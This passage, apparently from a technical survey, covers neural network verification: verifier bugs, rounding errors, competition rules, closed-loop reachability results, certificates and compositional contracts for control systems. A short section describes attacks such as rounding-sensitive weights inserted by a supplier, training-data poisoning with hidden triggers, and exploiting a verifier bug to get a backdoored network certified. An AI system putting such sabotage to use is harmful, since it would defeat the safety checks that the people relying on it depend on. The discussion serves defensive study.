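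Because all 225 properties are supposed to be true, this set cannot expose a false proof. Troxell and colleagues found a false proof with a separate set, in which they chose a distance greater than $r$. To refute robustness for a ten-class classifier, a verifier only has to show that one of the nine wrong classes can outscore the correct class. This verifier checked the wrong classes in turn but returned only the last result, so if the third class could outscore the correct one and the ninth could not, it reported the network as robust. The bug occurred only when a particular preprocessing step was switched on, and the developers have fixed it. The paper withholds the verifier's name because of anonymous review.

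Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier without knowing the correct answers. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that all intermediate values lie within the limits it has calculated. A value outside them proves that the calculation is wrong, even if the final answer is right.

### Rounding

Most verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers, whereas chips store numbers with a fixed number of bits. The braking network $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$ met the specification that it brakes at a rate of at least 3 at every gap up to 25 metres, but with nothing to spare. Suppose that a small onboard chip stores weights in steps of 1/16. The nearest available value to 0.2 is 0.1875, and at 25 metres the network now gives

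$$0.1875 \times 15 = 2.8125$$

The chip violates the proved specification at every gap between 24 and 25 metres.

Larger processors usually work with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. That is plenty for most purposes but not for all. Consider

$$s = (10{,}000{,}000 + x) - 10{,}000{,}000$$

with $x$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and suppose the car brakes if $s$ is greater than 0. In real numbers $s$ equals $x$, so a verifier can prove that the car always brakes. But 32-bit numbers of this size are all whole numbers. The chip rounds the sum in brackets to 10,000,000, $s$ becomes 0, and the car never brakes. If the chip subtracts the two large numbers first, the answer is correct again. The order matters because graphics processors split long sums among many units, and different programs split them differently.

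Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a network's supplier could insert them deliberately. Even in an ordinary network, an attacker can look for inputs where the two highest scores are almost equal, so that a tiny rounding error determines the class. Troxell and colleagues cite earlier research on both verifiers and rounding, including Kai Jia and Martin Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

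Verifiers also round their own calculations. If the true upper limit on an output is 2.50000001 and the verifier rounds it to 2.5, it may wrongly report a proof that the output never exceeds 2.5. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding upper limits up and lower limits down. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point errors on an ordinary processor, but they do not make this claim for its faster mode on graphics processors.

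### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes competitions between verification tools hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can be true as stated but false once the limits are widened. One tool could correctly prove the property as stated while another correctly refuted it under the wider limits.

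Under the organisers' 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool that reported a proof receives a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but no tool receives a penalty.

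The two-input network from the previous section shows the effect. Its output never exceeds 2, so the specification $y \le 2.00005$ is true. A tool that submits $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ as a counterexample obtains $y = 2$. Because this is only 0.00005 short of a violation, the tool gets 10 points, the same as a tool that proved the specification. A tool that submits $x_1 = 1.0001$ gets no credit because that input is not allowed, even though the output would be 2.0002, which violates the specification.

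This is a reasonable compromise for a competition. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its result on a very close case depends on the software version and processor. In a car or an aircraft, the onboard computer's results are what matter, and they may differ from the reference program's in these close cases.

### Proving a little more than necessary

The cheapest protection against rounding is a safety margin. Suppose one neuron adds up $n$ products of weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is roughly at most

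$$n \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \sum_i |w_i x_i|$$

whatever the order of addition. With 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, that is 0.006. If this neuron calculates the difference between two scores, engineers can prove that the difference exceeds 0.006 rather than 0.

Adding a margin for rounding errors makes some true properties impossible to prove. Later layers of a deep network can enlarge the errors of earlier ones, so a margin guaranteed to cover the whole network may be far larger than any error that actually occurs. The margin also does not protect against bugs in the verifier.

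### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can produce evidence for its answer, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the verifier has to record each step of a proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

In the two-input network, take the specification $y \le 2.5$ and the case in which both ReLUs are active. The output is then $2x_1$, and a violation would need

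$$2x_1 > 2.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 \le 1$$

The second inequality, multiplied by 2, contradicts the first. For this case, the verifier only has to record the number 2. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction, and it can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. It also has to confirm that the recorded cases cover every input. Such a checker can be a few hundred lines long, whereas a verifier contains many optimised routines for different layers and processors.

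The main drawback is the size of the proof. A search with a million cases and 10,000 multipliers for each would produce a proof with ten billion numbers, although many of them may be zero. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is correct, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any format.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues point out that developers must also add proof production to each verifier separately, while a benchmark can test any verifier. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require checkable proofs in the longer term, and they also plan a stricter evaluation of soundness. Until then, engineers who need more confidence can run two independently written verifiers, though the two may share a library or an external solver.

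Even a checked proof covers only the network as a mathematical function. If the checker works with exact fractions and the car's chip rounds, the proof does not account for the rounding errors.

### Verifying the implementation

Bit-precise verification closes that gap by treating every number as the string of bits the chip stores, and every addition and multiplication as the logical operation the chip performs. Manino, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *EnnCore*, describe a project by the universities of Manchester and Liverpool to do this for neural networks. They argue that verifying the mathematical model is not enough because some errors exist only in the implementation. Earlier researchers had found numerical errors in networks built with TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning library, and differences in output between networks and their compressed versions. Translating a network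 to run on graphics processors can add more errors, including security holes.

EnnCore aimed to build the first bit-precise verifier for neural networks that also scales to large ones. It builds on ESBMC-GPU, which checks programs written for Nvidia's graphics processors and had already found misclassified inputs in networks that use Nvidia's libraries. The project also aimed to make the approach faster by deriving facts that hold throughout a calculation and using them to rule out most cases.

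It needs such help because of the number of bits. In a model with real numbers, a weight is just a coefficient in an inequality. In 32-bit arithmetic, each number has 24 significant bits, and multiplying two of them involves up to $24 \times 24 = 576$ products of single bits. The 13,000 weights of one ACAS Xu network therefore require up to 7.5 million such products, before any additions or roundings. The result also applies to only one implementation, so engineers have to verify the network again if they change the chip or update the library.

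Manino and colleagues presented this as a plan, which they intended to test on a system for cancer diagnosis and another that predicts households' electricity use. In 2022 they considered industrial-size networks too large even for verifiers that ignore rounding. Bit-precise verification may be worth the effort for a small control network, but a margin and a good set of tests on the actual chip are more realistic for a large perception network.

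### Attacks outside the specified set

What even a perfect proof about the actual chip is worth against an attacker depends on what the attacker can change.

Manino and colleagues cite experiments in which graffiti on traffic signs caused a network to misclassify them. A typical robustness proof covers only small changes to the input, so it does not cover a sticker, which can turn white pixels black.

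Engineers can choose a different $X$. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can occupy $28 \times 28 = 784$ positions on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, and for each position a verifier lets the 75 colour values under the patch vary freely. Proofs for all 784 positions would rule out every attack with one patch of that size on that photograph. They would not cover two separate patches or a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, and a sticker fills more pixels as the car approaches.

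**False sensor readings.** An attacker who interferes with a radar or a satellite receiver can replace the reading entirely. Suppose the true gap is 10 metres but the attacked sensor reports 60. The braking network outputs 0, which is correct for 60 metres, and the car hits the vehicle ahead even though the network has violated no proved property. A robustness proof limits the effect of small errors in the reading, but no proof about the network alone can show that a plausible reading is false.

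A proof about the whole system is more useful here. In the crosswind example, the car stays within $1 + 3e$ of the middle if the sensor error never exceeds $e$. On a road that extends 4 units to each side, an attacker must therefore create an error of more than 1 to push the car off. Below that limit, the proof covers every timing and direction of the false readings, including the worst combination.

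**Poisoned training data.** Someone who can alter the training data may train the network to misbehave when a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears. Verification is done on the final weights, so a proof holds however they were produced. If a verifier proves that no image in $X$ changes the answer, then no image in $X$ contains a working trigger. Images outside $X$ may still contain one. For example, a stop sign with a bright yellow square on it lies far outside the sets usually verified.

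SoundnessBench shows how well someone who controls training can hide a trigger even inside $X$. Its networks give wrong answers at points that strong searches could not find, so testing alone would probably have passed them. A correct verifier would not have certified them, but a saboteur could exploit a known bug in the verifier to get such a network certified.

Poisoning can undermine the specification as well. If the attacker has labelled a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, a local robustness proof around that photograph shows that the network misclassifies the photograph and every small variation the proof covers.

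Robustness is only one security requirement. Manino and colleagues analysed the threats to their two applications and listed transparency, traceability, accountability and privacy alongside robustness. A detailed record of a household's electricity use can reveal private information even if no attacker makes the network predict that use incorrectly.

### Searching control code for physical attacks

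An attacker may be able to exploit control software that contains no neural network, because such software can have flaws that do no harm in any single step but lead to an accident after several. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) calls these flaws cyber-kinetic vulnerabilities and uses neural network verification to look for them. The controllers it studies are conventional programs, and the neural networks describe the physical process and the safety requirement.

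They examined simulations of a water tank and a car engine. The tank's controller opens and closes an inlet and an outlet, and the water level must not exceed 8 for 30 seconds. The engine's controller switches between four formulas for the throttle, and either the car's speed must stay below 100 miles per hour or the engine must stay below 4,300 revolutions per minute.

The difficulty is the number of possible runs. Both programs have four branches, so over ten steps there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences of branches. RampoNN reduces them in several stages:

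1. A solver calculates the lowest and highest command that each branch can give. One branch of the tank's program, for example, sets the inflow to between 0 and 1.
2. A network trained on simulations predicts the next physical state. RampoNN widens each prediction by an assumed limit on the network's error.
3. A second network calculates a safety score for the whole run. For the tank, this is the smallest value of 8 minus the water level, so a negative score means a violation. Nobody trains this network, because its weights follow directly from the requirement.
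4. Bound propagation through both networks gives limits on the score for all runs that begin with the same branches. If the lower limit is positive, RampoNN discards them all. If the limits include 0, it looks one step further.
5. For the sequences that remain, a conventional search tool, S-TaLiRo, tries to find an actual violation in the simulation. It varies the starting state and a signal added to the controller's input, which could represent false sensor readings.

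The fourth stage works only if the limits are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore replaced ReLUs with polynomials in Bernstein form. The value of such a polynomial is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest. For the largest engine model with these polynomials, the calculated set of outputs had 20 times the volume of the set found by sampling, compared with 18,700 times for a ReLU network of about the same size.

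Tsujio and colleagues gave each method three hours per run and looked up to ten steps ahead. S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time without finding any of the vulnerabilities that appear only after many steps. The version with ReLUs could discard almost nothing and also ran out of time. An earlier method without neural networks finished but found fewer vulnerabilities. Only RampoNN found the engine vulnerabilities that take ten steps to develop. The researchers report that it accelerated the search by up to 98.27%.

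They also used RampoNN to repair a controller. The first version had a single formula, and RampoNN took 40 seconds to find a way to exceed the limits. They added a second formula for speeds above 80 miles per hour. After about a minute, RampoNN found a new violation, with five steps under the old formula followed by five under the new one, so the repair had introduced a fault in the transition. The third version had four branches, and RampoNN searched for 17 minutes and found no violation.

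That last result does not prove that the controller is safe. RampoNN left a few sequences undecided, and S-TaLiRo searches them partly at random, so it can miss a violation. The sequences RampoNN discarded are safe only if the first network's error stays within the limit that Tsujio and colleagues assume.

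## Verifying the network together with the physical system

A car can crash even when its neural network meets its specification. The braking network $0.2 \times \max(0, 40 - d)$ brakes at a rate of at least 3 metres per second squared at every gap $d$ up to 25 metres, as its specification requires, and a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second stops in time. At 20 metres per second, the car brakes over the full 40 metres and still hits the vehicle at almost 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour), although every output met the specification. The specification does not include speed, and the network does not receive speed as an input.

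Each output also changes the next input. If the network brakes slightly too little, the car is faster and closer when the network next reads the gap. Later commands may correct or amplify this error, depending on the network and the physics together.

The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have the same problem. Katz and colleagues had proved that 42 of them never advise doing nothing about an intruder straight ahead. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether the aircraft actually miss each other. They made assumptions in the system's favour: perfect sensors, an aircraft that turns immediately as advised, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance at the same altitude, and calculated backwards from every possible collision, second by second,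 to find the states that could have led to it. They rounded these states to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on each grid point and did not have to analyse any layers. Where a path led back to a state outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, they refined the grid until they found runs in which the aircraft also collide under the original system, without rounding.

Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. But they checked for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the danger zone in less than half a second. The collisions they found are still valid, but a full safety proof would have to cover the time between checks.

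### One control period at a time

Most tools calculate forwards. Reachability analysis encloses all the states that the closed loop can get into and checks that the enclosure contains no unsafe state. The controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between, so the analysis proceeds one control period at a time:

1. Choose a start set, such as a range of gaps and speeds.
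2. Enclose the network's outputs for all states in this set, for instance by bound propagation.
3. Enclose the motion of the plant (the physical process under control) during one period, for all these states and commands.
4. Check this enclosure for unsafe states, take its final part as the new start set, and repeat.

Suppose the braking network updates once per second, the gap $d$ is between 30 and 31 metres, and the speed $v$ is between 10 and 11 metres per second. The network's braking rate $a$ is then between 1.8 and 2. One second later,

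$$v' = v - a, \qquad d' = d - v + \tfrac{a}{2}$$

Calculating with ranges gives speeds from 8 to 9.2 and gaps from 19.9 to 22. In the next period, the braking rate is between 3.6 and 4.02, which gives speeds from 3.98 to 5.6 and gaps from 12.5 to 16.01. Because the car keeps moving forward, the gap is smallest at the end of each period, so checking it then is enough here. After two seconds the car is at least 12.5 metres from the obstacle, whatever its exact starting state.

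### Why enclosures grow

The true gaps after two seconds run from 13 to 15.51 metres, so the calculated range is a metre too wide. The calculation combines the smallest gap with the weakest braking, although the network brakes weakest at the largest gap. The next period starts from the enlarged range, so the excess accumulates.

The shape of the enclosure can make this much worse. TORA, a standard test problem, has a cart attached to a wall by a spring. Apart from a small influence from the actuator, its position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$ follow

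$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1$$

where the dot means the rate of change. The point $(x_1, x_2)$ moves around a circle by one radian (about 57 degrees) per second, and a square of starting points turns with it. An upright box around the turned square has to be wider by a factor of $\cos 1 + \sin 1 \approx 1.38$. If a tool draws a new upright box every second for 20 seconds, the width grows by a factor of about 640. A start set 0.1 wide becomes 64 wide, although the true set has only turned. The safety requirement allows a width of 4. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

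Zonotopes avoid it for linear motion because they turn with the set. For the braking car, write the start set as

$$d = 30.5 + 0.5\lambda_1, \qquad v = 10.5 + 0.5\lambda_2$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ can each take any value from −1 to 1. Below 40 metres the network is linear, so a tool can insert these expressions into the equations and keep the symbols. After two periods,

$$d'' = 14.255 + 0.305\lambda_1 - 0.95\lambda_2$$

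which is exactly the range from 13 to 15.51.

Squares, products and sines in the plant's equations bend the set, and a zonotope has only flat sides. A Taylor model, as *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) defines it, combines a polynomial with an interval that contains the remaining error. Air drag, for example, depends on the square of the speed. If $v = 30.1 + 0.1\lambda$, then

$$v^2 = 906.01 + 6.02\lambda + 0.01\lambda^2$$

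A tool can keep the first two terms and replace the last with the interval from 0 to 0.01. Polynomial zonotopes similarly allow products of the symbols.

A tool can also split the set of initial states, as verifiers split a network's inputs, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For an aircraft model with 12 state variables, halving the range of each gives 4,096 pieces.

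*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability the central obstacle for nonlinear plants. Some tools analyse the network and the plant with different kinds of sets and lose precision when they combine them. Others translate both into one mixed-integer program, which becomes too slow to solve for large networks. The paper's method instead chains all the time steps into one large graph, in which copies of the network alternate with linear bounds on the plant's motion. It then applies branch and bound to the whole graph, splitting either neurons or the ranges of state variables. The method tracks how later states depend on the starting state, and the paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools.

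### The cruise-control benchmark

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for verifying continuous systems, has had a category for neural network controllers since 2019. One of its benchmarks is an adaptive cruise control. Each car has a position $x$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$, which follow

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001v^2$$

Here $a_c$ is the commanded acceleration, which the car's actual acceleration approaches with a delay of about half a second. The last term represents air drag. The car in front brakes with $a_c = -2$. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets $a_c$ for the car behind (the "ego" car), using the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, and the distance and relative speed between the two cars.

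For 5 seconds, the distance between the cars must satisfy

$$D_\text{rel} \;\ge\; 10 + 1.4\,v_\text{ego}$$

The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2 metres per second. The ego car starts between 10 and 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The initial distance between them is therefore at least $90 - 11 = 79$ metres, while the safe distance required by the rule is at most $10 + 1.4 \times 30.2 = 52.28$ metres. The smallest starting margin is 26.72 metres.

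All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the property, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The proofs cover every combination of starting values and 50 successive decisions by the network.

A short calculation shows how little this requires of the network. Without drag, the front car loses 9 metres per second in 5 seconds and travels 20.5 metres less than it would have at constant speed. Suppose the ego car simply continues at 30.2. In the worst case the distance after 5 seconds is

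$$79 + (32 - 30.2) \times 5 - 20.5 = 67.5 \text{ metres}$$

This is still 15 metres more than the rule requires. A controller that never brakes would pass the benchmark, break the rule less than two seconds later, and hit the front car after roughly ten seconds. The proof mainly rules out a controller that accelerates while the car ahead is braking. A steady acceleration command of about 0.9 metres per second squared would be enough to break the rule within the 5 seconds.

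### Results of ARCH-COMP 2026

The competition had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA from the Technical University of Munich, CROWN-Reach from the University of Illinois, immrax from Georgia Tech, and JuliaReach from researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach combine Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds or zonotopes for the network. immrax uses intervals and other flat-sided sets.

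The table covers 11 of the 12 benchmarks. It omits VerticalCAS, which also models a pilot's choices. Numbers are proof times in seconds, "violated" means the tool found a violation, and a dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| TORA, three controllers | 4 | 2.4–9.0 | 2.9–7.1 | 0.04 (two only) | 0.1–66 |
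| Simple car model ("unicycle") | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Double pendulum, second controller | 4 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | unclear | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
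| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 227 (smaller start set) | unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | unknown |

For immrax on attitude control, the results table lists a violation but the text describes a proof. On the single pendulum, immrax's result does differ from those of the other tools, because they model the network as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax models it as updating continuously. This difference changes whether the same network with the same pendulum meets the requirement, so a proof depends on the controller's timing as well as its weights.

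The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, which is tiny compared with those handled by verifiers that analyse networks alone. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only after the range of each of the six uncertain variables was reduced to a hundredth, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

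Training on whole sets of states instead of single points made verification faster in the navigation task, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a network trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for one from standard training.

No tool proved the pole-on-a-cart property for the full set of starting states. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so verifying a 10-second run takes 500 rounds of approximation, and after 8 seconds the pole has to stay within 0.001 of its target. CORA proved the property for a smaller set, with each starting range cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume.

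Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, although the spacecraft's dynamics are linear. The spacecraft may approach at no more than 0.2 metres per second plus an allowance that grows with distance. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear speed limit. The set of starting states probably contributes too, because at its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, which leaves almost no room for approximation errors. JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft stays within the limit when the starting speeds are halved.

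From 2025 to 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. They settled essentially the same cases on the same 12 benchmarks, but new software libraries cut JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Guarantees without a time limit

Reachability analysis of the cruise control stops after 5 seconds, and extending it makes the enclosures grow. Certificates avoid the time limit. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that separates safe runs from unsafe states. If $f$ gives the closed loop's next state, the conditions are

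$$
\begin{aligned}
&B(x) \le 0 && \text{for every start state } x\\
&B(x) > 0 && \text{for every unsafe state } x\\
&B(x) \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(x)) \le 0 && \text{for every state } x
\end{aligned}
$$

The system starts with $B \le 0$, and by the third condition it still has $B \le 0$ after every step, so it can never reach an unsafe state. Proving this doesn't require calculating the reachable set, because the third condition concerns a single step.

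For the braking car, with a network that updates continuously, this function works:

$$B(d, v) = v^2 + 0.2\max(0, 40 - d)^2 - 320$$

While the car brakes, the first term falls as fast as the second rises, so $B$ stays constant. In a crash, $d = 0$ and $v > 0$, so $B = v^2 > 0$. A car 40 metres away at 15 metres per second has $B = -95$ and will never crash. At the same distance and 20 metres per second, $B = 80$ and there is no guarantee. The highest speed the certificate allows at this distance is $\sqrt{320}$, or about 17.9 metres per second. If the network updates only ten times per second, it brakes slightly too late, so $B$ can rise and the proof needs a different function.

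A Lyapunov certificate shows that a system settles down. Let $x^*$ be the state where it should come to rest. A function $V$ is a certificate if, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

For example, if each step reduces the deviation $e$ from the desired gap by 20%, then $V = e^2$ falls by 36% per step. For complicated systems, the conditions usually hold only near $x^*$, so engineers look for a level $c$ such that the conditions hold wherever $V(x) \le c$. Since $V$ decreases, every run that starts in this region stays there and converges to $x^*$. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to check a learned candidate for $V$ with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

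A barrier certificate shows that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. For example, an aircraft that avoids collisions by circling forever would satisfy one. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) therefore combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov-like function that shows the system reaches its goal.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

The function for the braking car resembles the energy of a spring, and control engineers have long built Lyapunov functions by hand from such physical ideas. This rarely works for a plant with a neural network in the loop. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes how to train a second network as the certificate:

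1. A training program takes sample states and adjusts the certificate network until it meets the conditions on these samples.
2. A verifier searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the training program adds this state to the samples and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The training can be as unreliable as any other machine learning, because the guarantee comes only from the final check of the certificate. If the verifier is sound, a bad certificate wastes time but does not make an unsafe system look safe.

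In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied this loop to nine control tasks, which they published as the benchmark Cersyve-9. Each certificate network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Because the verifier returns only one counterexample at a time, they added a fast search that finds many at once, and ran the verifier only when the search found no more. They also trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces. Without such measures, verifying a small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours.

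They obtained valid certificates for all nine tasks. The last column gives simulation-based estimates of how many of the truly safe states each certificate certifies as safe.

| Task | State variables | Verifier runs | Final proof (seconds) | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 4 | 1.4 | 75% |
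| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 4 | 1 | 2.9 | 91% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 1 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 4 | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 2 | 311.9 | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 15 | 5.5 | 40% |

The robot arm needed 15 verifier runs because the fast search missed counterexamples 14 times. Its certificate covers only 40% of the safe states. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region certified as safe, since a smaller region makes the conditions easier to meet. In the extreme case, the region becomes empty, and the certificate satisfies every condition without covering any states.

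The robot dog example shows why the final check matters. An earlier team had trained a similar function and used it on a real robot without verifying it. Yang and colleagues found a starting state that this function rated as safe, but from which the robot violated its safety rule. Their verified function correctly rated the state as unsafe.

These are still small problems. In eight of the nine tasks, the controller is a simple linear rule, so the only large unknown is the certificate. Yang and colleagues also warn that the loop may fail to find a certificate that exists, and that the difficulties return with more state variables. The competition for neural network verifiers now includes Cersyve, with two networks per task, which should encourage faster checks. Abate sees an acute need for scalable methods and mentions replacing the verifier with statistical guarantees from samples.

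*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which uses failed reachability proofs to find where a controller needs correcting. It builds the corrections into the controller and verifies it again, so no backup has to run during operation.

### When the plant model is wrong

Both methods prove properties of equations that model the physical system. The airplane model in ARCH-COMP sets mass and gravity to 1 and includes no separate aerodynamic forces. The cruise-control model assumes that the car always reaches the commanded acceleration after a short delay, which is not true on ice. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing tools, but a carmaker could not use the resulting proofs.

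Replacing the plant with a learned model adds another error. Most neural network verifiers handle ReLUs much better than sines, so Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks to approximate every nonlinear plant. They acknowledge the mismatch with real robots and say their proofs apply to the approximated systems. This is enough for a benchmark, but without a bound on the approximation error, the certificates guarantee nothing about the original equations. Ladner and colleagues describe a similar benchmark on Lyapunov certificates for a quadrotor, in which a small ReLU network replaces the aircraft's equations.

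Control engineers have a partial remedy, which is to prove the property for a whole family of plants. Suppose the car's brakes deliver at least 80% of the commanded rate, and that the share may vary from moment to moment. A more cautious certificate is

$$B(d, v) = v^2 + 0.16\max(0, 40 - d)^2 - 256$$

With brakes at exactly 80%, $B$ stays constant while the car brakes, and with better brakes $B$ falls. The guaranteed safe speed drops from 17.9 to $\sqrt{256} = 16$ metres per second. The loaded van with brakes at 50% lies outside this family. Including it would lower the safe speed to 12.6, which is why the van crashed at 15.

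*Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (2024) applies a related idea to stability. If the mismatch between the plant and its model is limited, the closed loop stays stable as long as the learned part of the controller does not amplify signals too much. Designers can therefore reduce this amplification until stability is guaranteed, but the controller may then react less strongly than it should.

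Larger allowances for error also enlarge the reachable set, so a property that holds for the real plant may become impossible to prove. The unicycle benchmark allows for a disturbance of only 0.0001 in the car's acceleration. The size of the allowance has to come from measurements. For the brakes, engineers would have to test worn pads, wet roads and full loads to justify the figure of 80%, and the certificate does not cover a car whose brakes are worse than that.

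## Building system proofs from proofs of the parts

Reachability tools analyse a network and its plant as a single object. This works for small networks and a few state variables. But a car combines parts that often come from different suppliers, such as planning software, brakes and a camera network with millions of weights, and no tool can analyse all of them at once. The alternative is to prove properties of each part separately and then show that these properties together make the system safe.

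### Contracts

A component meets its contract if its guarantee $G$ holds whenever its assumption $A$ about the surroundings does. If the output of component 1 is the input of component 2, the basic rule of this assume-guarantee reasoning is

$$\frac{A_1 \Rightarrow G_1 \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2 \qquad A_2 \Rightarrow G_2}{A_1 \Rightarrow G_2}$$

The three statements above the line together imply the one below it. The first and third each concern a single component, so different teams can prove them with different tools. The second only compares two contracts, so checking it doesn't require looking inside either component.

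Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 20 metres per second:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Clear daylight, obstacle first visible from more than 50 m | A distance reading every 0.1 s that is at most 2 m off |
| Planner | A distance reading every 0.1 s that is at most 2 m off | Full braking command while the obstacle is still more than 40 m away |
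| Brakes | Dry road, pads in good condition | Braking at 6 m/s² or more within 0.3 s of the command |

The planner commands full braking at the first reading of 44 metres or less. The previous reading was above 44, so the true distance was above 42, and the car has moved at most 2 metres since. The obstacle is therefore more than 40 metres away, as the planner's contract requires. The car travels up to 6 metres during the brakes' delay and another $20^2/(2 \times 6) = 33.3$ metres while stopping, or 39.3 metres in total, so it stops at least about 0.7 metres short of the obstacle.

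The derivation uses only one fact about the camera network, its error limit of 2 metres, so it also holds for any more accurate camera.

The system proof no longer holds if even one assumption is false. If fog makes the camera overestimate the distance by 5 metres, the braking command may not come until the obstacle is 37 metres away, in which case the car hits it at 5.3 metres per second (19 kilometres per hour). On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, the impact speed can be 11.3 metres per second (41 kilometres per hour). In both cases the planner meets its contract, and none of the three proofs contains a mistake.

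In a closed loop, components can also depend on each other's guarantees. The camera network may give accurate distances only up to a certain speed, because faster driving blurs the images, while the planner can keep the speed down only if the distances are accurate. Such a circular argument is valid if each guarantee relies only on guarantees at earlier moments. The proof then proceeds by induction over time steps, beginning from a safe start.

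### Separating the network from everything else

Daggitt and colleagues apply this idea to the whole system at once. They write it as $W(S(N))$, where $N$ is the neural network, $S$ the conventional software around it and $W$ the physical world. To show that the system has a safety property $\Phi$, they look for a property $\psi$ of the network alone and prove two statements:

$$\psi(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{for all } f:\;\; \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f)))$$

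It follows that $\Phi(W(S(N)))$ is true. A network verifier can prove the first statement. The second is ordinary mathematics about every function with the property $\psi$ and does not involve the weights. People can prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks a proof step by step as its user builds it.

For the car in the crosswind, a hand-written formula $s - 2s'$ kept the car within 1.75 units of the middle. Daggitt and colleagues require the network to stay close to this formula:

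$$|s'| \le 3.25 \;\text{ and }\; |s| \le 3.25 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |f(s', s) - (s - 2s')| < 1.25$$

If $\eta$ is the difference between the network and the formula, the earlier calculation becomes

$$p'' = \delta'' + \varepsilon - 2\varepsilon' + \eta$$

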